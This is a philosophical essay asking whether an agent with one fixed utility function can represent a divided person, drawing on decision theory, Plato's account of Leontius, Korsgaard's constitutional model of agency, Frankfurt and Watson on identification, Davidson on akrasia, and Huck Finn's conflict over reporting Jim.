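# Can an agent with one fixed goal represent a divided person?

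## What a fixed goal is, and what it means for a person to be divided

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should fit together with its beliefs and desires. In the standard picture, an agent ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and takes the action it expects to do best by that ranking. But philosophers, psychologists and novelists have often described people as having parts that want different things. One part may put family first while another holds that a stranger's need counts as much as a brother's, and the person may act on one view on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Whether the standard picture can fit such a person depends on what "fit" and a few technical terms mean.

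### Preferences, utility functions and fixed goals

To prefer one option to another is to take it to be more desirable or more worth choosing. Some economists equate a person's preferences with their choices. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), treat a preference as a judgement that explains the choice. Equating preferences with choices leaves no way to describe a person as torn. On that view, a man who gives money to his brother while thinking he should have given it to strangers simply preferred giving it to his brother.

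A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. When the results of its options are uncertain, the agent prefers the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The numbers need not measure pleasure, money or self-interest. A mother who would die to save her child has a utility function that assigns a higher number to the child's survival than to her own.

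In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences a function of this kind can capture. They considered preferences between lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities, and laid down four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, and either prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
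- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, then replacing A with B as one prize in a lottery never makes the lottery worse, whatever the other prize is.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. That function is unique except for its zero point and unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for the same temperatures.

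Each axiom has its critics. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off than if it had refused them all. In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), an academic prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate post at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant post at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. A dean charges $20 for each swap to a contract the academic prefers, so after three swaps the academic has the original contract again and has lost $60.

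Independence is harder to defend. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No utility function over sums of money yields both preferences, a result known as the Allais paradox. These people may simply dislike losing a certainty, so a person can lack a utility function without being divided.

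The theorem also doesn't require preferences to stay the same over time. A person could satisfy all four axioms on Monday with one utility function and on Tuesday with another. A fixed goal is a stronger condition. It is one utility function over outcomes that governs all of an agent's choices and does not change with time, mood or situation. An agent with a fixed goal may still act differently on different days because its circumstances change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who assigns a utility of 5 to staying dry with an umbrella, 0 to getting wet, and 10 to staying dry with free hands. If the chance of rain is 60%, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the chance fell to 30%, leaving it at home would be better with the same utilities, 7 against 5.

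### Many values in one person

A sub-agent is a part of a person or system that has its own ranking of outcomes and some control over what the person or system does. A person can have several values without having sub-agents. Someone looking for a flat may care about rent, light and the distance to work, and each would give a different ranking of the flats. If she scores each flat on all three, weights the scores and adds them up, every flat gets one number. The rule that assigns these numbers is a utility function, and it is a fixed goal if the weights do not change.

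The same holds for moral values. Suppose a person has money to give away and two ways of looking at the choice, one loyal and one impartial.

| Option | Loyal part | Impartial part | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the brother | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Split the money | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Give it all to strangers | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The loyal part's score of 6 for splitting the money means that it is indifferent between the split and a gamble with a 60% chance that the brother gets everything and a 40% chance that strangers do. If each part's score counts for half, the split scores 6, while giving everything to the brother or to strangers scores 5. The split wins whenever the loyal part's weight is between 0.4 and 0.6. Above that range the brother gets all the money, and below it the strangers do. Whatever the weights, a person who always chooses by this weighted sum has a single fixed goal, even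 if they feel pulled both ways every time.

Suppose the parts take turns in charge. On the first day the loyal part gives the money to the brother. The next day the same choice comes up in the same circumstances, and the impartial part gives everything to strangers. No fixed strict ranking of the three options yields both choices, because a strict ranking has only one option at the top. Taking turns is also worse than splitting the money by each part's own standards, since each scores 10 on one day and 0 on the other, an average of 5, while splitting the money both times would have given each an average of 6.

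A small change to the example distinguishes a divided person from one who is indifferent between the brother and the strangers and ranks both above the split. If the sum were slightly larger whenever it went to the brother, an indifferent person would help him every day, because the extra money would break the tie. A person whose parts take turns would still give to strangers whenever the impartial part was in charge.

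Börgers and Postl (2009), in *Efficient compromising*, study the same structure in two people. One ranks an Italian restaurant first, an English one second and a Chinese one third, and the other ranks them in reverse. Börgers and Postl score each person's favourite 1 and least favourite 0. With equal weights, the compromise, here the English restaurant, is efficient when its two scores add up to more than 1. In the case of the brother and the strangers, the compromise's scores add up to 1.2.

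That scaling is a convention, and changing it can change which option wins. A utility function has no natural unit, so doubling all of the loyal part's numbers, to 20, 12 and 0, leaves its preferences unchanged. But the sums are now 20 for the brother, 18 for the split and 10 for the strangers, so the brother wins. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "multimatum"*, likewise base their two-agent rule on a common scale for both agents' preferences. "Equal weight" therefore means little until someone specifies how a unit of loyalty compares with a unit of impartiality, and neither part's preferences contain that information.

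Counting a person's motives also doesn't show whether a single ranking can represent their choices. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) describes someone who tries to be as moral as possible but acts selfishly whenever the most moral option would require too great a sacrifice. Given a choice between making a modest gift to charity and keeping the money, this person makes the gift. If giving away everything is added as a third option, the most moral option becomes ruinous, so the person acts selfishly and keeps the money. A single ranking cannot place the modest gift above keeping the money in the first case and below it in the second.

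Kalai and his co-authors compare this with a similar rule, which is to follow morality as long as some option is moral enough and otherwise follow self-interest. People who follow either rule have two motives, but only the first rule needs two rankings. A single ranking captures the second rule completely. It puts the sufficiently moral options first, in order of their morality, and then all the others in order of their benefit to the chooser.

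### Three senses of "represent"

Saying that a utility function represents a person can mean that it predicts what the person will do. It can also mean that it describes the mechanism behind their choices, so that something in the person really does weigh outcomes this way. Or it can mean that the person could look at the function's ranking of outcomes and accept it as their own.

Suppose the loyal part takes over for good. From then on the brother always gets the money, and the loyal part's utility function predicts every choice and describes what is in control. But if the impartial part still objects each time, the function leaves out something the person thinks, and it is doubtful that the function represents the whole person.

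The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not close these gaps. It shows that an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms exactly when they can be represented by the expected value of a utility function. It does not show that anything in the agent computes that function, and behaviour alone may not settle whether anything does. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong argue that we cannot infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour if we don't know how rational it is. For example, a man who keeps giving to his brother may be doing what he wants, or he may want to be fair and keep failing.

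Prediction has a different problem, because a function can fit the record too easily. For any person, one can write a function that gives 1 to whatever the person in fact does and 0 to everything else, and the person maximises it perfectly. Grace (2021), writing about arguments that advanced AI will pursue goals, discusses a creature that just twitches on the ground and has a utility function of this kind. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, describes an agent that always picks the action beginning with the letter A. A person whose parts take turns can be fitted just as easily, by giving the value 1 to "the brother on Monday" and "strangers on Tuesday". Such a function cannot predict anything, since nobody can write it without first knowing what the person will do.

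The trick works because there is no limit on how finely one may describe an outcome. Gustafsson points out that without a limit, any sequence of choices counts as rational. The psychologist Amos Tversky concluded in 1975 that the theory then becomes "empty" (quoted in Baccelli and Mongin 2021, *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*).

But some redescriptions are fair. Baccelli and Mongin discuss an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a guest takes the smaller of two pieces of cake, but takes the middle one when a third, larger piece is added. Judged by size alone, the guest is inconsistent, because the middle piece is the one the guest turned down when there were only two. The choices are consistent if the guest thinks it rude to take the largest piece.

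Philosophers have proposed several rules for telling the fair cases from the empty ones. John Broome would treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Following James Dreier, Baccelli and Mongin object that an observer can always think up a reason that would make the choices rational, even if the agent acted for a different reason. If a rule has to be chosen, they favour treating outcomes as different only if the agent actually prefers one. That seems the right test for a divided person too. Neither the loyal part nor the impartial part cares which day of the week it is, so a utility function that mentions Tuesday misdescribes them both. However, a person who sincerely valued giving each cause its turn might well have a fixed goal.

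Explanations that appeal to several parts can be just as empty. Kalai and colleagues prove that any pattern of choices from a set of N options can be explained by at most N − 1 rankings, if different rankings may govern different choices, and that almost all patterns need that many as N grows. They conclude that such an explanation is more meaningful the fewer rankings it uses. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, reach a similar result for theories in which several selves combine their preferences into one decision. Even when the method of combining them is fully specified, such theories typically rule nothing out unless the number of selves is limited. A list of someone's choices is therefore weak evidence of either unity or division. Better evidence includes what the person says, regrets or tries to prevent.

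### Is there one ranking, does it stay fixed, and whose is it?

An example from Armstrong's *Humans are not agents* shows why all three of these questions are needed for any case of a divided person. Armstrong imagines someone who does not want to live beyond a hundred but who will, in every year of life, want to live until the next. Satisfying the long-term wish means dying at a hundred, while satisfying the short-term wish every year means never dying. So at the outset, no single ranking of a longer and a shorter life fits everything this person wants.

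Armstrong then adds two philosophers, one who advises people to follow their long-term preferences and one who advises them to follow their short-term ones. Whichever philosopher the person meets first will win the argument, and the person will never change their mind again. The meeting therefore leaves them with one fixed ranking. But a third party chose which philosopher they would meet first, and could just as easily have produced the opposite ranking, which the person would have defended with equal conviction. This makes it hard to say whether the ranking belongs to the person, to the part of them that the first philosopher favoured, or to the third party.

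## Plato's Leontius: reason as the ruler of a divided soul

In Plato's *Republic* (1930, in Paul Shorey's translation), Socrates tells a story about a man named Leontius as part of an argument that the soul has parts. "Soul" here means roughly what we would now call the mind, including wants and emotions. Leontius was walking up to Athens from its port when he noticed some corpses at the place of public execution. He wanted to look at them but was disgusted by the desire. He resisted for a while and covered his head. Then the desire overpowered him, and he ran up to the bodies, staring, and cried to his own eyes, "There, ye wretches, take your fill of the fine spectacle!"

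### From conflict to parts

Plato's argument starts from the principle that one thing cannot act in opposite ways at the same time, with the same part of itself and towards the same object. Apparent exceptions can be resolved by describing them more carefully. When a man stands still while moving his hands, Plato says, one part of him is at rest and another part is moving. An archer pushes the bow away with one hand and pulls it closer with the other.

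Plato then considers a thirsty man who refuses to drink:

1. Thirst in itself is a desire for drink, and not for good drink or healthy drink. So far as the man is thirsty, he is drawn only towards drinking.
2. Something holds him back from the same drink at the same moment.
3. By the principle about opposites, one and the same part of him cannot be doing both.
4. So his soul has at least two parts. The one that holds him back works by calculation, and Plato calls it reason. The other is appetite.

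The first step matters because if thirst were a desire only for wholesome drink, a man who learned that the water was bad would stop wanting it, and there would be no conflict to explain.

Plato uses Leontius as evidence that the soul has a third part. Leontius is angry with his own desire, so Plato concludes that anger does not belong to appetite. It does not belong to reason either, since small children are full of rage long before they can reason, and animals have it too. Plato calls this third part *thumos*, usually translated as "spirit". When reason and appetite conflict, he expects spirit to side with reason unless a bad upbringing has corrupted it.

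The principle about opposites does not prove all this. A man who wants to drink and also wants not to drink has opposed desires, but that doesn't mean he is doing opposite things. A single weighing of the two desires could settle the matter, as it did for the person choosing a flat. If opposed desires were enough to show separate parts, the soul would also have far more than three. A man who wants an expensive dinner and wants to keep his money has two conflicting appetites, so appetite would have to split as well.

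Other philosophers have denied that the soul has parts. Shorey's notes to the *Republic* cite Descartes, who held that the soul is a single thing and that its supposed lower part is really the body. They also cite the Victorian writer Leslie Stephen, who thought it meaningless to speak of reason fighting passion if that makes reason a faculty separate from the emotions. Shorey thinks Plato's practical point holds whether or not the soul has parts. When the dying Sir Philip Sidney passed his cup to a wounded comrade, something different in kind from thirst overcame his thirst.

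Leontius is a better case for division than the thirsty man. The thirsty man may have weighed the pleasure of drinking against the harm, and no conflict remains once he puts the cup down. Leontius covers his head to stop himself looking at the corpses, looks anyway, and then curses his eyes for it. Neither the corpses nor his reasons have changed in between. One fixed ranking could explain why he looked if resisting became more unpleasant the longer he stood there, until looking was the better option, but then he would have no cause to be furious about it.

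### Souls that reason, honour, money or lust rules

Plato's remedy is to put reason in charge. He argues that it can think ahead for the entire soul and knows what is good for each part and for all three together. Spirit enforces reason's decisions. Appetite, the largest part, has its own work to do and must not take over. A person who achieves this becomes "one man instead of many". Plato compares the result to three notes in harmony and calls the opposite condition a civil war.

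Reason is a controlling part, but it is supposed to take the good of the other parts into account, whereas the loyal part in the example of the brother and the strangers followed only its own ranking. This makes reason's ranking more like the weighted sum than like either of the rankings that went into the sum. But Plato never gives weights, such as how much comfort a person should give up for a given amount of honour. He leaves this to the wisdom of the ruler.

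Plato also wants the other parts of the soul to consent. In a temperate person, all three parts agree that reason ought to rule. This is hard to reconcile with his remark soon afterwards that a part which rebels against reason is by nature fit to be its slave.

In Books VIII and IX, Plato describes four worse souls, in which something other than reason rules. In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (2008, first published in 1999), Christine Korsgaard reads them as four ways of governing oneself badly. The timocratic person lives for honour. He fights well for his city but may be unable to surrender when that is best for it, because surrendering looks shameful. The oligarchic person lives for money and suppresses his expensive desires because they are unprofitable. Plato says such a man is in a way two people, and a strong enough temptation can make him lose control.

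The democratic person treats all his desires as equals and hands control to each as it comes along, as if by lot. Korsgaard illustrates this with a student named Jeremy, who sits down to study for an exam. He feels restless and goes for a walk. On the way he sees an interesting title in a bookshop window, but before he finds the book he meets a friend, Neil, who invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without the beer, and his head hurts too much to study. His desires take turns controlling him, much as the loyal and impartial parts did, and whether he achieves anything depends on whether they happen to fit together.

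The tyrannical soul grows out of this disorder. Corrupting companions implant in a young man what Plato calls "a master passion", and everything else in him comes to serve it. Unlike Jeremy, he has a single, unwavering end by which he ranks everything else. Of all the people in the *Republic*, he would be the easiest to predict from a fixed goal. Yet Plato considers him the worst off and the least able to do what he really wants, because the passion enslaves the better parts of his soul. His fixed ranking belongs to the part that won, so on Plato's view it can't be enough to have some part or other in control.

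The tyrant's *disunity* is harder to explain. Korsgaard objects that the unity of the lovers of honour and money and of the democratic person depends on luck, since each holds together only until the wrong situation comes up. She accepts that the tyrant's trouble is different. She compares his obsession to a delusion, around which a person can organise everything else but loses touch with the world by doing so, and she admits that this is only a sketch.

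### The Combat Model and the Constitutional Model

Korsgaard's larger aim is to replace what she calls the Combat Model, in which reason and passion fight for control of a person. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume complained that people constantly describe inner conflict this way and praise those in whom reason wins. He answered that reason is not a force at all, so there is no fight. Korsgaard thinks this keeps the basic picture, in which a person's actions result from whichever forces in them are strongest.

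She argues that the Combat Model has no place for the person. If reason and passion fight and the stronger one moves the body, it is unclear how an action differs from a blush or a twitch, which are also effects of things going on inside someone. If instead the person chooses between reason and passion, we need to know who this person is, if they are neither of the two, and on what basis they choose. If they compare the merits of reason and passion, they are already on the side of reason, and it is a mystery how they could ever choose passion.

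The Constitutional Model, which she finds in Plato, gives the parts different jobs. Appetite proposes an action, reason decides whether to take it, and spirit carries out the decision. Similarly, a city's people might ask for roads, its rulers approve or reject the request, and its officials do the work. The model also improves on Plato's argument for parts, because the parts have different jobs even when they don't conflict. A thirsty woman who sees nothing wrong with the water still has to decide to act on her desire to drink.

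Korsgaard concludes from this that a movement is a person's own action only if it comes from their constitution, meaning the whole arrangement in which reason has the job of deciding. She compares the person to a city. If a Spartan attacks an Athenian, it is an attack by Sparta only if he is a soldier acting on the orders of Sparta's rulers, because Sparta's constitution gives them the job of deciding on war. In the same way, an action, unlike a twitch, has the whole person as its author. A desire that moves the body without going through the person's way of deciding is like a Spartan who attacks without orders.

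A second argument concerns identification, the relation to a desire or principle that makes it the person's own. If you want to do both A and B but can't, you might choose A because of a principle you hold. If that principle were just a third force that happened to push you towards A, you would only be watching the conflict. Korsgaard argues that you have to identify with the principle to see yourself as the one who chose.

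However, she thinks that a person should identify with the constitution, not with reason alone, and that reason has authority only because the constitution gives it the job of ruling. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), which develops the essay, Korsgaard says that one part ruling another produces a "merely apparent" unity. She uses an example about states to show that strength of numbers doesn't give anyone authority either. Ninety-eight people want to decide things by majority vote, and two want to put a man named Solomon in charge. The ninety-eight can't settle this by pointing out that they are the majority, because the dispute is about whether the majority should decide.

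If Korsgaard is right, being a unified agent is different from having a fixed goal. A person's constitution is their way of making decisions, and it can stay the same while their ranking of outcomes changes. Korsgaard's just person adopts principles provisionally and revises them when an unforeseen case comes up. The tyrant has a fixed ranking but, on her account, a defective constitution.

### Can the ruler be divided too?

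Plato describes the parts of the soul much as if they were people. Appetite agrees that reason should rule, and spirit comes when reason calls, like a dog to a shepherd. In Book IX, as Korsgaard acknowledges, he even pictures appetite as a many-headed beast, spirit as a lion and reason as a human being. But if a small human being inside us makes our decisions, we still have to explain how that human being decides.

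Reason may well be torn too. Someone deciding between a brother and a group of strangers can have a good argument on each side, with no hunger or anger involved. By Plato's principle about opposites, reason would then have two parts. Those parts would need a ruler, which might itself be torn and need another ruler, without end.

The natural reply is to treat the parts as offices rather than people. Thirst can make drinking seem attractive without having views about who should rule. Reason is the person's own activity of deciding whether to act on a desire, so it doesn't require a second person inside. Korsgaard's model allows this reading, although she concedes that the *Republic* supports both.

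I think this stops the regress, but it doesn't resolve the conflict within reason. A court of nine judges can disagree and still give a ruling because it has a rule for counting votes. Plato's test for a just action is whether it preserves the harmony of the soul, which doesn't settle the choice between the brother and the strangers if either gift would preserve it.

In *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a critical notice of Korsgaard's book, Garnett (2011) finds another regress in Korsgaard's argument about identification. A person can step back from a desire and see it as just a force, but they can step back from a principle in the same way. They would then need a further principle to judge the first, and could step back from that one too. Korsgaard answers that the regress ends with principles that anyone must follow in order to be deciding at all. Garnett says that this may be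 right, but that Korsgaard cannot assume it here, because her argument was supposed to establish that such principles exist.

Garnett adds that in practice, people stop reflecting when they have to act, and rely on something they have not yet questioned, which could as easily be a desire as a principle. He borrows an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A mother concludes that she ought to give up her child for adoption, but she cannot bring herself to sign the papers, even though she hasn't changed her mind about the reasons. Keeping the child still seems to express who she is, and Garnett sees no good reason to deny that it is her action.

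### If action requires unity, can anyone act badly?

Leontius's reason did not approve of looking at the corpses. If a movement is a person's action only when it comes from a constitution in which reason decides, it seems that Leontius did not act, and that something in him ran up to the bodies instead. We could then hardly blame him, or anyone else who does wrong because they are divided.

Korsgaard raises this problem herself and answers that an action that does not fully unite the person is defective but still an action. She compares it to a house with a leaking roof. A house is a shelter that people can live in, so the leak makes it a bad house, but it stops being a house only if it falls too far short of that standard. Similarly, an unjust law passed by the correct procedure is still the state's law. People who live for honour or money therefore do govern themselves, but by the wrong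 law.

Garnett finds the idea of degrees promising but thinks Korsgaard relies on two kinds of unity. A person has the first kind if they have some settled way of deciding, so that one part can speak for the whole. The comparison with Sparta supports the claim that action requires this kind, but it is hard to see how it could come in degrees. The second kind is how well the person's way of deciding holds them together. It clearly comes in degrees, but Korsgaard needs a separate argument that action requires it. As Garnett points out, republics separate their powers on purpose, and no one thinks their constitutions defective for lacking this second kind of unity.

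Garnett also doubts that Jeremy is a good example of disunity. All evening, Jeremy follows his principle of doing whatever he most wants at the time. When he comes to want fresh air more than study, he gives up the aim of studying, so he isn't failing to pursue an aim he still has. A just person could have the same evening. Suppose the book is a rare edition that Jeremy has long wanted to give his father, and Neil is someone he hopes to win over. Each change of plan is then sensible, even though he still comes home with nothing.

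The tyrant is an even harder case for Korsgaard. If being united means sticking to one end, he is more united than Jeremy, although Plato ranks the tyrant lower. If it means having a principle and following it, all five of Plato's souls are united. I think this is Garnett's strongest point. Korsgaard needs a sense of "unity" in which the tyrant has less of it than the just person, and her comparison with delusion doesn't provide one. Plato can at least say that the part that rules the tyrant's soul ignores the good of the other parts, but a ruling part could treat the others badly without making the soul any less united.

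One might defend her by arguing that wicked people are bad at getting things done. Chappell (2010), in a review of *Self-Constitution*, gives the example of Hitler, who got up at ten, ranted at his generals and slept through the afternoon. This is weak evidence, because Chappell grants in a footnote that Hitler may have been more effective in the 1930s, and because a lazy man can still have a single obsession. Chappell also suggests, against her, that we often experience values that really do conflict, and that being conflicted may then be the rational response. The philosophers Jeff Sebo and Elijah Millgram go further and deny that agents must be unified at all.

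*Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action* (Pauer-Studer, 2017) may offer a better way to account for bad action. It treats Kant's categorical imperative, the rule of acting only on principles one could will as universal laws, as both a constitutive and a regulative rule. A constitutive rule determines what counts as an action, while a regulative rule sets out how agents should act. If someone can meet the constitutive standard but not the regulative one, Leontius could count as acting and still act badly.

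Korsgaard shares this problem with Hume's followers. She has argued that they cannot explain irrational action either, if they hold both that people always do what best satisfies their desires and that doing so is rational. *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality* replies by distinguishing how strong a desire is in general from how strongly it moves someone at a given moment. This distinction fits Leontius rather well, since his wish to keep away from the corpses might be stronger over his life as a whole, even if the sight of them might have given his wish to look more force that day.

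Even if Korsgaard can solve the problem of bad action, unity at one time doesn't guarantee that a person's values will last. She discusses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a young Russian nobleman, a socialist, expects to inherit large estates and plans to give them to the peasants. He also expects to become more conservative with age, so he signs a contract now that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later begs her to. Korsgaard says that he is at war with himself, because he treats his future opinions as obstacles and never asks whether they might be right. Chappell reports her as arguing that if his wife can hold him to the plan, he should be able to hold himself to it.

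Garnett replies that a thoroughly good person could end up in the same position. She might have solid evidence that she will later stop understanding some moral reasons, and she might then have a duty to limit the damage in advance. She would be plotting against her future self for good reasons, and no principle she could adopt today would stop her values from changing.

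## Huckleberry Finn: two moralities in one person, and the wrong one in charge

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), Huck, a boy running away from his violent father, travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Jim fled because his owner, Miss Watson, was about to sell him to a trader from further south. In chapter 16 they think they are close to Cairo, Illinois, where Jim will be free, and Huck begins to feel that he is helping to rob Miss Watson of her property. He has grown up in Missouri, where most white people regard slavery as right, so his conscience torments him. Then Jim says he will save up to buy his wife and children, and will have the children stolen if their owner won't sell. Appalled, Huck decides to paddle ashore and report Jim, and at once feels "light as a feather".

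As Huck sets off in the canoe, Jim calls after him that he is the best friend Jim ever had. Huck feels sick but keeps paddling. Two armed men hunting for runaway slaves stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them the truth, can't get the words out, and says "He's white." He then leads them to believe the man is his father and has smallpox, so they keep away. He goes back to the raft "feeling bad and low", sure he has done wrong.

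Like Leontius, Huck does something he condemns himself for. But most readers think Huck is wrong to condemn himself.

### Sympathy against conscience

In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett (1974) describes the episode as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. By sympathy he means any kind of fellow-feeling, which is different from a judgement about what to do. For example, a mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor may long to hold on to the child even though she knows she should hand it over. Huck thinks he was in the same position and was too weak to do his duty.

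Bennett points out that Huck's reasons all support his conscience: Miss Watson never did him any harm, he could have paddled ashore and told somebody, and Jim's children belong to a man he doesn't even know. Huck doesn't think about what he owes a friend, and Jim's words simply "take the tuck all out of" him.

Twain's later comments suggest that Huck has two moralities, whereas this reading gives him one morality and a feeling that gets in its way. Introducing the episode for a reading tour in 1895, Twain called it a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience". Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, draws on the text Twain read aloud, in which Huck hears Jim call and "couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". In another passage for the tour, Huck complains that his conscience would have kept him awake for a week if he had given Jim up, and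 will now keep him awake just as long because he didn't. If Huck's conscience contained only the rules of Missouri, he would have had no reason to feel guilty about turning Jim in. Holton concludes that Huck must already see some moral force in his loyalty to Jim.

The smallpox lie also looks like the work of a sub-agent, not just a feeling that stopped Huck from speaking. A boy who had merely lost his nerve might have said nothing, but Huck begs the men to come and help his father, which makes them guess the disease and back off.

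A utility function that ranked Jim's freedom above Miss Watson's property would have predicted what Huck did. It would also have predicted his choice in chapter 31. After two conmen betray Jim, Huck writes to tell Miss Watson where Jim is, then tears up the letter and accepts that he will go to hell. But Huck would disown the function that best predicts his choices, because if anyone had asked him which outcome was better, he would sincerely have given the opposite ranking.

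### Which part is Huck?

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt proposed a test for whether a desire is a person's own. People have desires about their desires, and can want one rather than another to move them to act. Frankfurt imagines an addict who hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to abstain, but gives in to his craving and takes the drug. Frankfurt thinks this unwilling addict can truthfully say that the craving is a force not his own, because he has sided with his desire to abstain. A second addict has the same craving but doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt calls him a "wanton" and denies that he is a person in the full sense. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II* calls this a bit stipulative, since an adult with no preferences about which desires to act on would surely still be a person.

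In the canoe, Huck resembles the unwilling addict. He wants his sense of duty to win and struggles to "brace up" and speak. By Frankfurt's test, then, the conscience is Huck's own and his loyalty to Jim is a foreign force, which few readers would accept. Back on the raft, Huck tries to become a wanton when he decides to stop worrying about right and wrong and do "whichever come handiest at the time". In chapter 31 the result changes again, because Huck seems to side with his loyalty when he tears up the letter. He can do this while still believing it wicked, since Frankfurt doesn't require people to approve morally of the desires they side with.

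Watson (1982), in *Free Will*, objects that a desire about desires is just another desire. This leads to the same kind of regress that Garnett found in Korsgaard's appeal to principles, since any further desire that endorsed Huck's wish to obey his conscience would need endorsement too. Watson also asks where such desires come from. The citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose society conditions them from birth, may want to have exactly the desires that move them, in which case Frankfurt's test would count those desires as their own.

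Watson had offered an alternative in an earlier paper, *Free Agency* (1975), which distinguishes wanting something from valuing it, which means thinking it good. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face but see nothing good in doing so. In other cases, a person values what they want, but wants it more strongly than they value it. For example, someone may think celibacy is the best life for them, still regard giving up sex as a loss, and later give in to temptation.

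Each person therefore has two rankings of their options, one by how strongly they desire each option and the other by how good they think it is. A utility function fitted to someone's behaviour describes the ranking by desire. For Watson, the ranking by value is the person's own point of view, and an action is unfree when the person's own desires prevent them from getting what they value most.

This test also favours Huck's conscience. Unlike the squash player, Huck seems to see something good in Jim's friendship, and he expects to feel just as bad if he turns Jim in. But when he thinks it over, he ranks Miss Watson's rights higher. Gary Watson admits in a footnote that conditioning is a problem for his own theory too, and Huck's case shows how much it matters. Twain recalled that in his own Missouri childhood the newspapers never criticised slavery and the preachers said that God approved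 of it, so Huck's considered values may reflect his neighbours more than himself.

Frankfurt later tried to stop the regress with the idea of wholeheartedness. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), he compares deciding between desires to checking a sum. A person could go on checking for ever, but it isn't arbitrary to stop once they are confident that another check would give the same answer. Likewise, a person who sides with a desire without reservation, and doesn't expect further reflection to change that, needs no higher desire to confirm it. They may still feel a contrary desire, as long as they are not unsure which desire they side with. Michael Bratman looks for the stopping point in a person's settled policies instead, and Korsgaard in their constitution.

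By this standard, neither side is yet Huck while he is in the canoe, because he hasn't wholeheartedly taken either one. He isn't sure "whether I was glad I started or whether I warn't". This seems truer to the scene than Frankfurt's first answer. But a person can be wholehearted about bad values. Bennett discusses Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century theologian who taught that the saints in heaven would rejoice to see the damned suffer, and who apparently felt little pity that might have made him doubt it. If Huck had absorbed Missouri's morality that completely, he would have handed Jim over wholeheartedly.

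### How can anyone act against their own judgement?

Akrasia is acting intentionally against one's own judgement of what is best. In *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970), the philosopher Donald Davidson set out three claims that are each plausible but seem inconsistent together:

1. If a person wants to do A more than B and believes they are free to do either, they will intentionally do A if they intentionally do either.
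2. If a person judges that it would be better to do A than B, they want to do A more than B.
3. People sometimes intentionally do B even though they believe they are free to do A and judge A to be better.

Huck judges it better to report Jim than to lie. If the second claim is true, he also wants to report Jim more than he wants to lie. The first claim then implies that he won't intentionally lie instead of reporting Jim, but he does.

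One response is to deny that akrasia happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* observes that if someone freely does B but says that A is better all things considered, we may wonder whether they really think so. Or perhaps they lost control of themselves. The philosopher J. L. Austin mocked this second explanation by describing a diner who calmly takes more than his share of dessert, without snatching. Another response is that the will works independently of judgement. *Making Sense of Akrasia* objects that this makes it a mystery why people so often do what they judge best.

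Davidson keeps all three claims by distinguishing two kinds of judgement. A conditional judgement is that A is better in light of all the reasons the person has considered, while an unconditional judgement is simply that B is better. A person can make both without contradicting themselves, much as they can accept that the evidence makes rain likely and still believe that it will stay dry. The three claims are consistent because the second is about unconditional judgements, whereas akratic people act against conditional ones. Their mistake is to violate what Davidson calls the principle of continence, that we should do what we judge best on the basis of all the available reasons.

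Davidson claims that weak-willed people judge unconditionally in favour of what they do. This fits Huck well in chapter 31, where he goes through the reasons for sending the letter and then sides with Jim. It fits chapter 16 less well, because there he calls himself a coward even as he gives in. Tenenbaum notes that many philosophers reject Davidson's claim.

Some recent accounts give the akratic person two serious judgements. In *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia*, Sebo (2014) suggests that a person can make two best judgements at once and act on the less comprehensive one. *Acting against your better judgement* (2020) adapts Davidson's view by defining a better judgement as one about what is desirable from the perspective one thinks one ought to have. Huck could then believe that he ought to have the perspective of a well-brought-up person, judge from that perspective that he should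 report Jim, and still see saving Jim as desirable.

Davidson still had to explain why anyone would set aside the principle of continence, that one should do what one judges best. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982), he discusses a man who trips over a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge. On the way home, the man worries that the branch may stick out and hurt someone. He goes back to return it to the path, although he judges that the trip isn't worth the trouble. His worry is a reason to go back, but not a reason to reject the principle. It makes him ignore the principle anyway, so one mental state causes another without being a reason for it.

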